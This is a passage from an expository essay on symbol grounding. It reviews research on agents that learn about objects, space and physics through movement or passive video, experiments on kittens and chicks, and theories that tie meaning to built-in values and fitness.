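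The second world is a flat grid of small squares, each with a random value. Three objects, each 20 squares by 20, lie on it. The agent sees the grid through a sensor that covers 3 squares by 3 and returns nine numbers. It explores a first scene completely and stores the movement that leads from each input to every other. The objects then move 350 times, sometimes covering one another, and the background has a 5% chance of changing each time. In each new scene, whenever the agent meets an input it remembers, it makes the stored movements and checks whether the expected inputs follow. Laflaquière and Hemion describe the procedure in more detail.

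Movements within an object keep working because the object's parts move together, while movements within the background work only until the background changes, on average after 20 scenes, or about 6% of the total. Spectral clustering found three groups with reliable links, which matched the three objects, and a much weaker group for the background.

The agent gains the ability to predict what it would sense after a given movement once it recognises one part of an object, much as someone who sees the cap of a bottle knows where to look for the label. It does not need the final clustering for this. Laflaquière and Hemion used clustering mainly to display the result, and they set the number of groups by hand.

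They also ran a one-dimensional version in which the background never changed, and the background formed a second group, almost as reliable as the object. For this agent, an object is anything whose parts stay in the same arrangement, including a permanent background. The designers made sure that the objects were rigid, that none overlapped in the first scene, and that a given command moved the sensor by the same amount wherever it was. The agent would not recognise an object that had rotated or whose values had changed slightly because of noise.

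In the simulation of a visual field, a 10-by-10-pixel camera views white squares on a black background and can move in eight directions. Four receptive fields, each 5 by 5 pixels, divide the image. The program sorts the contents of the fields into ten clusters. For every movement, it then estimates the probability that a given cluster in one field will lead to a given cluster in another.

If the camera moves right by the width of a field, for example, whatever was in a right-hand field appears in the field to its left. The agent learned to predict such shifts. It also learned regularities from the scenes, such as that vertical edges tend to stay in view when the camera moves up or down. When the researchers replaced the squares with random noise, the regularities from the scenes disappeared but the shifts remained. This control separates what the agent learned about its camera from what it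 learned about its surroundings.

The program used the same ten clusters for all four fields. The justification was that all the fields receive the same kinds of input over time. This assumes that a feature has the same code wherever it appears, an assumption Laflaquière criticises in convolutional networks. His later simulation with a random response for every pixel is a harder test.

### Why the simulations pre-process their input

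All three simulations transform the input before the agent learns from it, for practical reasons. K-means gives the program a limited number of separate states, so that it can count transitions between them. In the object world, the contrast filter mentioned earlier discards about 90% of the possible inputs. The authors treat the two steps as equivalent, and state in a footnote that any random criterion would do because the filter's purpose is "not to carry information about the actual sensory input".

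That is plausible for the filter. If the agent always kept the same random tenth of its inputs, it would still find that some of them moved together. But it is not true of k-means, which works because it merges readings that lie close together, and these usually come from the same position of the wall. If the program instead sorted the readings in the wall simulation into 430 random groups, each group would contain readings from many positions. Every group would then follow every other about equally often, and the agent would find nothing. The pre-processing in this simulation therefore does more than save computation, because the choice of which readings to merge affects what the agent can learn.

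### How a sense of space can come from prediction

The agent in the object world knew how far each command moved its sensor. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) asked whether an agent that doesn't know what its motors do could discover how the positions its sensor can reach are arranged.

This approach comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who suggested in 1895 that we acquire the idea of space by finding that our movements can cancel out changes in the world. If an object moves a metre away, we can restore the original view by moving a metre towards it, but we cannot undo a change in its colour by moving.

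In the simpler of their two simulations, the sensor can reach a 5-by-5 area of a larger grid and returns four numbers. Three motors control it, but the third has no effect. The other two set its column and row by an uneven rule, which Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz give in an appendix:

position = 4∛m − 2

To reach positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the agent has to set a motor to 0, 0.016, 0.125, 0.42 and 1 respectively. Changing the setting from 0 to 0.016 therefore moves the sensor as far as changing it from 0.42 to 1, although the second change is nearly 40 times as large.

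The agent could discover that these changes are equivalent if the world sometimes shifts. Suppose the sensor finds input A at −2 and input B at −1. The first change of command then takes it from A to B. If the whole grid shifts three squares to the right, A is at 1 and B is at 2, so the second change takes the sensor from A to B. An agent that represents both changes the same way can use what it learns about one to predict the effect of the other.

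The agent is a neural network with two parts. An encoder turns a motor state into a code h of three numbers. A predictor receives the current code, the current sensory input and the code of the next motor state, and has to predict the next input:

(h_t, h_{t+1}, s_t) → s_{t+1}

Training rewards only accurate predictions. It does not directly reward codes that resemble positions in space.

The researchers collected 150,000 pairs of successive readings for each run, with random motor states, and varied when the world moved. It could move between the two readings of a pair, never move, or move only after a pair was complete. They repeated every condition 50 times. To judge the codes, they measured whether neighbouring positions had similar codes, and whether distances between codes matched real distances after the best linear adjustment. In the grid world, the results were as follows:

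| When the world moves | Prediction error | Do neighbouring positions have similar codes? | Do distances match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each pair | High | No | No |
| Never | Low | Yes | Partly |
| Only between pairs | Low | Yes | Yes |

In the other simulation, an arm with three segments moved a camera around a room full of random objects. The camera's 16-by-16 colour image gave the agent 768 numbers. The results were broadly similar, with two exceptions. Even when the room moved within each pair, the codes partly reflected the arrangement of positions. The researchers attribute this to the walls, because the camera never sees the far left of the room when the arm reaches to the right, so each motor state goes with a different range of views. When the room never moved, the codes were sometimes distorted because different places looked alike. Moving the room between pairs removed this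 ambiguity.

These results are good evidence that prediction can produce a map of space as a by-product, but weaker evidence about passive learning. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compare the condition in which the world moves within each pair to the data that a passive learner usually receives. But the agent in that condition still knew its motor states. The world did not stay still long enough for it to make a prediction, a problem that a passive learner with an ordinary video does not have.

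The designers assumed that the body had a fixed base, that the world only slid from side to side as a rigid whole, and that small movements caused small changes in the input. They also used the true positions to score the codes, which the agent could not have done. The agent can, however, predict what it will see from another posture. The researchers leave locating external objects for later work.

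In *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020) extend this approach to agents that can travel. Such an agent can receive many different inputs in the same posture, so they describe movements instead of postures. Their agent has to be able to repeat a movement and to tell whether two movements are the same, but it doesn't know where any movement takes it. They prove that, under certain conditions, predictions combine in the same way as the movements they belong to. For example, if the agent steps right and then left, combining the two predictions gives the original input. The agent can therefore work out that two sequences of movements are equivalent by finding that they lead to the same predictions. The proof requires every movement to be reversible, which is not always realistic, since a robot may be able to jump down from a ledge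 but not back up.

### A curious robot and a toy elephant

Most of these agents operated in simple simulated worlds, but Henry and Kennington (2024), in *Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot*, used Cozmo, a small physical robot with treads and a camera. They put it in a white arena about 76 cm by 51 cm, with a toy cat and a toy elephant. The robot rotated, drove up to 8 cm forwards or backwards, looked, and returned to the centre. It did this 300 times in about three hours.

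The robot chose its movements by a simple form of curiosity: it tried to predict what it would see after each movement, and it preferred movements for which its predictions were improving. Whenever the program had more than 30 observations for one range of movements, it divided that range in two. In the main experiments, it chose the division that made the views within each part as similar as possible. Each resulting category is a range of movements that lead to similar views.

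The robot ended up with 16 categories. To find out how distinct they were, Henry and Kennington trained a simple classifier on 80% of the observations and tested it on one view from each category. It identified 5 of the 16 correctly with one vision system and 6 with another. Guessing would get one right on average. They judged that in 8 of the errors with the first system and 6 with the second, the classifier had chosen a category that looked much the same as the correct one. Their judgement is reasonable, because 16 categories are a lot for two toys and a white wall, but it also means that the robot had divided some views more finely than their appearance justified.

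Cozmo was not a naive agent. The first vision system used YOLO, an object detector that learned from labelled pictures, and CLIP, which learned from captions. The second replaced them with SAM, which divides an image into segments, and DINOv2, which learned without captions. Even then, the researchers had to program the robot to ignore segments below a brightness threshold they chose to suit the white arena. So the robot used movement to form its categories, but pre-processing had already determined which views counted as similar.

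Engineers can also let the effects of action shape the pre-processing. *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (2026) presents a robot that handles objects at random and learns to predict how they will move and feel. The network has to make its predictions from short codes of zeros and ones for objects and actions. Such short codes can keep only some of the differences between objects, and training favours those that affect the predictions. Two balls of different colours could therefore share a code if they both roll when the robot pushes them, while a ball and a box of the same colour would need different ones. The robot then uses the codes to plan actions and categorise objects it has not handled before.

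## Whether action is necessary and whether it is enough

The agents that learn by moving all relate their sensory input to their motor commands, but a naive agent understands those commands no better than its sensor readings. A long table of how each command changes each input is still a code, and a critic can ask what that code stands for. This regress objection applies Bickhard's complaint about encodings to the remedy in *Grounding Perception*.

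### Four places on a ring

A small example shows how far the objection applies. An agent lives in a world of four places on a ring, at north, east, south and west, and receives a different code (A, B, C or D) at each. It has two commands, p and q. One moves it one step clockwise and the other moves it one step anticlockwise, but the agent does not know which is which.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the codes to the places. The agent tries its commands and learns that p leads from A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A, and that q does the reverse. Knowing which codes are neighbours reduces the 24 assignments to 8, since A could be at any of the four places and B on either side of it.

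| What the agent knows | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| There are four codes | 24 |
| Which codes are neighbours | 8 |
| Also that p moves it clockwise | 4 |
| Also that A is at north | 1 |

Further movement cannot narrow down the 8 possibilities, because the agent could have had exactly the same experiences under any of them. "Clockwise" and "north" refer to things outside its table, so somebody else has to supply the last two facts, and to that extent the regress objection is right.

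A passive learner can also narrow the possibilities to 8. Suppose it receives the codes in order while somebody else moves one step at a time. It will find that B or D follows A but C never does, and from this it can infer which codes are neighbours. If interpreting the codes meant working out which place each one stands for, moving would have no advantage over watching.

But the agent that moves has learned how its commands relate to its codes, which is all it needs to steer. It can get from A to C by issuing p twice, and this works under all 8 assignments. The watcher could not do this even if it were given the controls, because it would not know which command leads from A to B. For the watcher, p could be clockwise or anticlockwise under each of the 8 assignments, which makes 16 possibilities. The agent's experience leaves only 8, because p must be clockwise if B is clockwise from A, and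 anticlockwise if it is not.

Choe and colleagues hold that their line-following agent only has to be able to perform the movement. A command turns the wheels whether or not anything interprets it, so the regress of interpretation stops at the command.

However, it stops only for use. The agent can go to C at any time, even though nothing in its table settles whether C is north or south. On the theory of reference that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, C might still refer to the southern place, because that place causes the code and the agent has come to rely on it.

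### Still pictures, ordered pictures and hidden commands

Michael Garcia Ortiz, one of the roboticists behind *Grounding Perception*, later helped to write a proof that some representations cannot be learned without action. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, start from a definition by Irina Higgins and colleagues. In this definition, a symmetry is a change that can be undone and combined with others, such as a step to the right. If f(w) is the code for a state w of the world, and g is a symmetry, there has to be a matching operation on the codes:

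f(g · w) = g · f(w)

On the ring, this means that stepping clockwise and then reading the code gives the same result as reading the code and then moving to the next code in the cycle. The definition also requires each kind of change to affect only its own part of the code.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that a collection of unordered observations is not enough to learn such a representation. Suppose an agent's command changes its colour from red to green to blue and back to red in one world, and from red to blue to green and back to red in another. An unordered collection of still pictures would be the same for both worlds. In an experiment with a disc that reappears on the left when it leaves the picture on the right, a network trained on still pictures learned the disc's position. A second network needed records of both pictures and actions to learn how each action changed that position.

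The theorem does not fully support the paper's title. The proof compares unordered still images with transitions paired with actions, but does not consider ordered video without actions. If the agent in the example kept changing colour in the same direction, a video would show which world it was in.

Ordered video has a different gap, which the ring can illustrate. Compare the original commands with a pair that swap places instead of stepping round:

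| Starting code | p, stepping | q, stepping | p, swapping | q, swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | D | B | D |
| B | C | A | A | C |
| C | D | B | D | B |
| D | A | C | C | A |

From every starting code, the same two destinations are available in both worlds. If the mover chooses between p and q at random, the recordings from both worlds have the same statistics, so a watcher can never tell the worlds apart. An agent with its own controls can tell them apart in two steps. If it starts at A and issues p twice, it ends up at C in the first world and back at A in the second.

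*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. Its example is a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The video cannot show whether the set is faulty or someone out of view is using a remote control.

Schur's solution is to film several people and keep track of who is watching. If the channel changes in 10% of the minutes when one viewer is in the room and in 60% when another is, the viewers must be doing something, provided that they affect the set only through their actions. For viewer e, the chance of seeing o′ after o is

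p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o)

Here a is the hidden action, and πₑ is how often viewer e chooses it. If the viewers' habits differ enough and the number of actions is known, the actions' effects can be recovered, up to relabelling.

The first version of the theorem treats each observation separately, so it allows the actions to be relabelled differently at each one. In the table, for example, the swapping world is the stepping world with p and q exchanged at B and D. To rule this out, Schur has to assume that observations form a continuous space, that an action's effects change smoothly across it, and that no two actions ever have the same effect. The same relabelling must then apply across the whole space, and a few examples with known actions are enough to identify it. An agent with motors produces these examples whenever it moves, while an agent that only watches has to get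 them from someone else.

### What networks learn about physics from video

The theorems concern what a watcher could learn in principle. Researchers at Meta have tested how much a network learns in practice from video alone, using V-JEPA, which predicts the code of a hidden part of a clip and has no access to actions. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events they do not expect. The researchers showed the network pairs of clips. One clip in each pair showed something physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They measured the network's "surprise" as the difference between the code it predicted and the code of what happened next.

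Surprise was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on one test, 66% on a second and 62% on a third. Guessing would give 50% on each, and untrained networks scored close to that. A network trained on only 128 hours of different videos still got more than 70% right on every property in the first test.

These are the method's best figures, since the researchers chose the clip length that worked best for each property. The network also did little better than an untrained one on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The researchers suggest that it may have seen too few such events, or that an agent may have to handle objects to learn how they affect one another.

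A harder test, IntPhys2, has moving cameras, shadows and more natural obstructions. People classify 96.44% of its clips correctly. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that four video networks scored between 50% and 54%. One had learned from over a million hours of video. Another, which scored 50%, had learned from 472 hours filmed by cameras on the heads of three young children, on the theory that such footage might be better training data than internet video.

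Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by comparing what they see with how they move. A head camera records what a child saw while turning or reaching, but not the motor commands behind those movements, so the network learns passively even though the child did not. None of the four networks received movement data, so the experiment cannot show that such data would have helped.

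Surprise may also be a poor measure of what a network has learned. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, with videos of a falling ball. The ball had either a solid platform or a hole below it, and it either stopped at that height or kept falling. The network's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whatever was underneath, so a ball landing on a platform registered as more surprising than one falling through it. In another test, replacing a clip with a single frozen frame raised the error for most clips.

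A simple classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's codes could tell possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time. Hristov and colleagues conclude that a network's codes can contain information about physics that its prediction error does not reflect. They also tested three other networks that do receive actions. Giving these networks the wrong action raised their prediction error every time, but changing the colours often did too.

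A network can learn some regularities about objects from watching video passively, which refutes the claim that it can learn nothing that way. No network trained on passive video has yet come close to a person's grasp of physics, and nobody has shown whether the lack of action is the reason.

### A million hours of watching and 62 hours of moving

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) also provides the clearest example of what a little action adds. The researchers first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the network that produces the codes and trained a second one to predict how a robot arm's movements change those codes. The second network's training used less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering an arm by remote control.

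To use the system, someone gives it a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The program imagines many possible movements and chooses the one that minimises

|P(a; s, z) − z_goal|

where z is the code of the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, a is a movement, P predicts the next code, and z_goal is the code of the photograph. The arm makes the first movement, and the program plans again.

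The researchers tried this in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. For comparison, they used Octo, which learns to copy the movements people made and had trained on over a million robot recordings. The table shows the average success rates, from ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
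| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo copies demonstrated actions while V-JEPA 2 plans its own, so the difference in their results may not come from the video. A third system, Cosmos, was trained on 20 million hours of video and given similar robot training, but it never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. Still, V-JEPA 2's result fits the ring well, because most of what the arm needed could come from watching, and a comparatively small amount of movement connected what it had learned to commands.

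The connection also depended on the camera's position. Assran and colleagues defined each movement as a distance and direction relative to the arm's base, and the program had to infer those directions from the picture, often with the base out of view. When they moved the camera round the table, the directions it inferred rotated too, almost in proportion. They eventually tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked.

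They also describe how the robot could correct the error on its own. It would make random movements, list the movements the program infers from the pictures (A) and those the arm made (B), and find the matrix W that makes AW closest to B. In their measurements this matrix was close to a pure rotation, so the program could rotate every movement it plans by the same amount. They did not use the correction in their experiments, but it resembles what Laflaquière hoped a plug-and-play robot would do with an unfamiliar sensor.

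### Guessing the actions

Since almost all video comes without a record of anybody's commands, several groups now train networks to infer them. The inferred commands are called latent actions. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, train two networks together on ordinary online videos. One looks at two successive codes and produces a latent action z, and the other tries to predict the second code from z and everything before it:

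zₜ = g(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

sₜ₊₁ ≈ p(s₀, …, sₜ, zₜ)

The first network could make prediction trivial by copying the whole next picture into z, so the researchers limit how much information z can hold. To test whether the limit worked, they spliced unrelated videos together. If z contained the whole next picture, the error would be no higher at a sudden change of scene than elsewhere, but it more than doubled.

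Some latent actions carried over from one video to another. When the researchers applied the latent actions from a clip of a man walking left to a clip of a flying ball, the predicted ball stopped and moved left. In a clip with two people, only one started to walk, the one standing where the man had been. Across videos that show thousands of different bodies and have only a camera in common, the network had learned something like "whatever is in this part of the picture moves left".

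A latent action may not correspond to anything an agent did. If leaves move in the wind, the network has to account for that motion too. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified, linear version of the method and finds that it is closely related to principal component analysis. As in the example of the lamp and the obstacle, such a method favours whatever varies most, whether or not an agent can control it.

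A latent action may also mean different things in different contexts. *Olaf-World* (2026) tries to prevent this by tying each latent action to its effect over a whole sequence. According to *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026), researchers still interpret individual latent actions largely by watching the videos they came from. In doing so, they provide the same outside help that Laflaquière noticed in the case of the unlabelled cat.

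To control a robot, a system has to connect latent actions with real ones. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a small network to do this on recordings of a robot arm with known movements. Their system then planned about as well as the version of V-JEPA 2 that had learned from real actions, but less well than the best specialised systems. The small network needed an image of the scene as well as the command, because the same command moves the arm in different directions on the screen depending on where the camera stands. Without the image, the network learned to output a latent action that produced no movement.

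*DreamDojo* (2026) uses latent actions to train a robot's world model on videos of people, on the grounds that video without actions may teach the model too little about cause and effect. So even researchers who rely heavily on passive video try to add actions to it. The real commands can be few and introduced late in training, but none of these systems controls a robot without them.

### Kittens, chicks and pictures on the skin

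In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on whether animals must act in order to see. They kept ten pairs of kittens in the dark except for three hours a day. During those hours, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum, harnessed to one end of a rotating bar. The other rode in a small gondola at the opposite end, so it saw the stripes move in much the same way without causing the movement.

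Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered towards a table and blinked at approaching objects. On a glass floor with a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other, they stepped down on the shallow side every time. The kittens that had ridden did not reliably put out their paws or blink, and they chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After some time moving freely in the light, they caught up.

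The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Choe and colleagues draw from it, which is that seeing has no content until an animal can connect it with movement. All three tests measure whether a kitten uses what it sees to guide its body, which the passive kittens could not do while they were on the ring. The tests do not show whether the passive kittens could tell one shape from another. The passive kittens could also move their legs, but this had no effect on where they went, so they may have learned that what they saw had nothing to do with walking. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens held still while they watched toy cars race round a track also learned to avoid the deep side, which suggests that the passive kittens in the original experiment may have lacked something interesting to look at.

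Experiments with blind people provide similar evidence. Paul Bach-y-Rita connected a video camera to a grid of small vibrating points that pressed the picture onto a blind person's skin. According to Choe and colleagues, the users gained something like vision only if they moved the camera themselves. But these users were adults who already knew there was a world in front of them, so they were like the engineers in O'Regan and Noë's story, not like a naive agent.

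Newly hatched chicks are closer to naive, since an experimenter can control everything they see from the first day. In 2013 Justin Wood reported raising chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one that rotated through a 60-degree range on a screen. In their second week, the chicks could usually tell it from an unfamiliar object, even when it was shown from angles they had never seen.

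The chicks could walk about, so the experiment does not separate the effects of seeing and acting. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood addressed this by training networks on pictures from a virtual copy of the chamber. The networks received no motor commands and learned to give similar codes to pictures that came close together in time. A simple classifier trained on these codes could recognise the object from new angles. For this task, the order of the pictures was enough, although the classifier needed labels, which chicks do not receive.

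Evolution has already done some of the pre-processing for animals. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found that chicks with no visual experience prefer to approach dots that move like a walking animal rather than dots that move in other ways. Choe and colleagues point out that mammals are born with cells that respond to edges at particular angles, and with circuits in the spinal cord that can produce rhythmic movements without sensory input. The evidence from animals therefore shows what a partly prepared learner can do with a little experience, but we can learn much less from it about an agent that starts with nothing.

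### Whether an agent needs built-in values

The agent on the ring can reach any code but has no reason to prefer one. The chicks' attraction to moving dots is such a preference, and it exists before the chicks have learned what the dots are. Preferences may also be the only way to give meaning to smell and taste. Choe and colleagues do not expect their method to work well for these senses, although sniffing can change how a smell seems. They cite the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who argued that a brain state can get its meaning either from skills, as in their model, or from reward and punishment. Smell and taste would get their meaning from reward and punishment, since they often indicate whether something is good to eat.

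Georgeon and Sakellariou, in *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, build agents with likes and dislikes but no information about what they like. Each agent has a list of interactions, each with a value. If it tries to step forward and bumps into something, that counts as a different interaction with a different value. The program does not contain the concept of a wall. The agent learns sequences of interactions and gives each sequence the sum of its values. If B is worth −1 and C is worth 5, and B usually makes C possible, the agent learns to accept B because the pair is worth 4.

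With a positive value for stepping forward and a negative one for turning, the agent travels in straight lines and turns mainly to avoid collisions. If turning has the positive value, the agent spins on the spot. The designer chooses these values, so the agents would fail Taddeo and Floridi's test. But the values only make some interactions more attractive than others, and the agent still has to learn what each interaction leads to.

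A built-in value is harder to explain when it applies to something the agent must first learn about. Evolution can make sugar taste good because the tongue has a receptor for it, but it cannot mark in advance the brain cells that will respond to the sight of a cake, since those cells acquire their role through learning and may differ from person to person. Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, discusses this problem in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a part that learns a model of the world from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part with built-in drives, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus. The learned model is a large set of unlabelled patterns, which are as uninterpreted for the drives as raw input is for a naive agent.

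Byrnes proposes that the drives do not have to interpret it. Each one sends out a simple signal, such as "sugar now", and a learning circuit finds out which patterns in the model tend to come before the signal. In its simplest form, the circuit predicts

ŷ = w · c

where c lists which patterns are active and w is a list of weights. When the true signal y arrives, the weights change by half of (y − ŷ)c. Suppose seeing a cake activates only the first pattern, and sugar follows each time. The first weight rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. In another person the same sight may activate the ninetieth pattern, in which case the ninetieth weight rises in the same way. The circuit would work equally well after any relabelling of the patterns, so nobody has to know the code in advance.

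In an earlier essay, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes discusses an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge that supports this picture. A lever appeared whenever rats were about to receive a squirt of extremely salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while craving it. They seem to have learned that the lever predicts salt separately from whether salt is good, and the craving changed only whether salt was good. The explanation is less complete for drives without their own sensor, such as the wish for other people's respect. Byrnes considers those a harder problem.

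A signal such as "sugar now" partly serves as a label, as illness does when it teaches an animal which berries to avoid. An agent with such a signal is therefore not fully naive in the sense of *Grounding Perception*, but the signal gives it much less than a set of categories would.

The theoretical biologist J. H. van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, argues that all meaning comes from values. Every organism has a fitness, which is its expected rate of reproduction. He supposes that organisms also contain an estimate of their fitness, spread through the body. When the estimate is low, the organism varies its behaviour a lot, because carrying on as before would probably be fatal. When the estimate is high, the organism changes little. In computer simulations, this strategy helped populations survive.

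According to van Hateren, the estimate is about fitness, because lineages whose estimates had nothing to do with fitness would have died out. Each input to the estimate is then about the part of the world it corresponds to. For example, a state that signals alarm when a predator is near is about danger. The account allows for mistakes, since an organism may include something irrelevant in its estimate, as a superstitious person does.

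Van Hateren thinks it matters that the estimate controls random variation instead of directly causing a particular response. This part is less persuasive, because the estimate refers to fitness as a result of selection removing the alternatives, and selection would also have removed organisms whose direct responses were badly matched to their surroundings. Without the random variation, his theory is much like Millikan's.

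Both theories give little reason to think that a newly built robot's states have meaning, because the robot has no ancestors. Van Hateren considers giving machines the ability to reproduce without limit, but expects people would find this unacceptable. He leaves open whether any other goal could give a machine's states meaning, and whether such a goal would stay stable. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is more encouraging, because it gives a history of learning the role that van Hateren gives to a history of reproduction. Under their theory, the robot that learned to prevent overheating could have states about the lamp, even if an engineer decided that overheating was bad.
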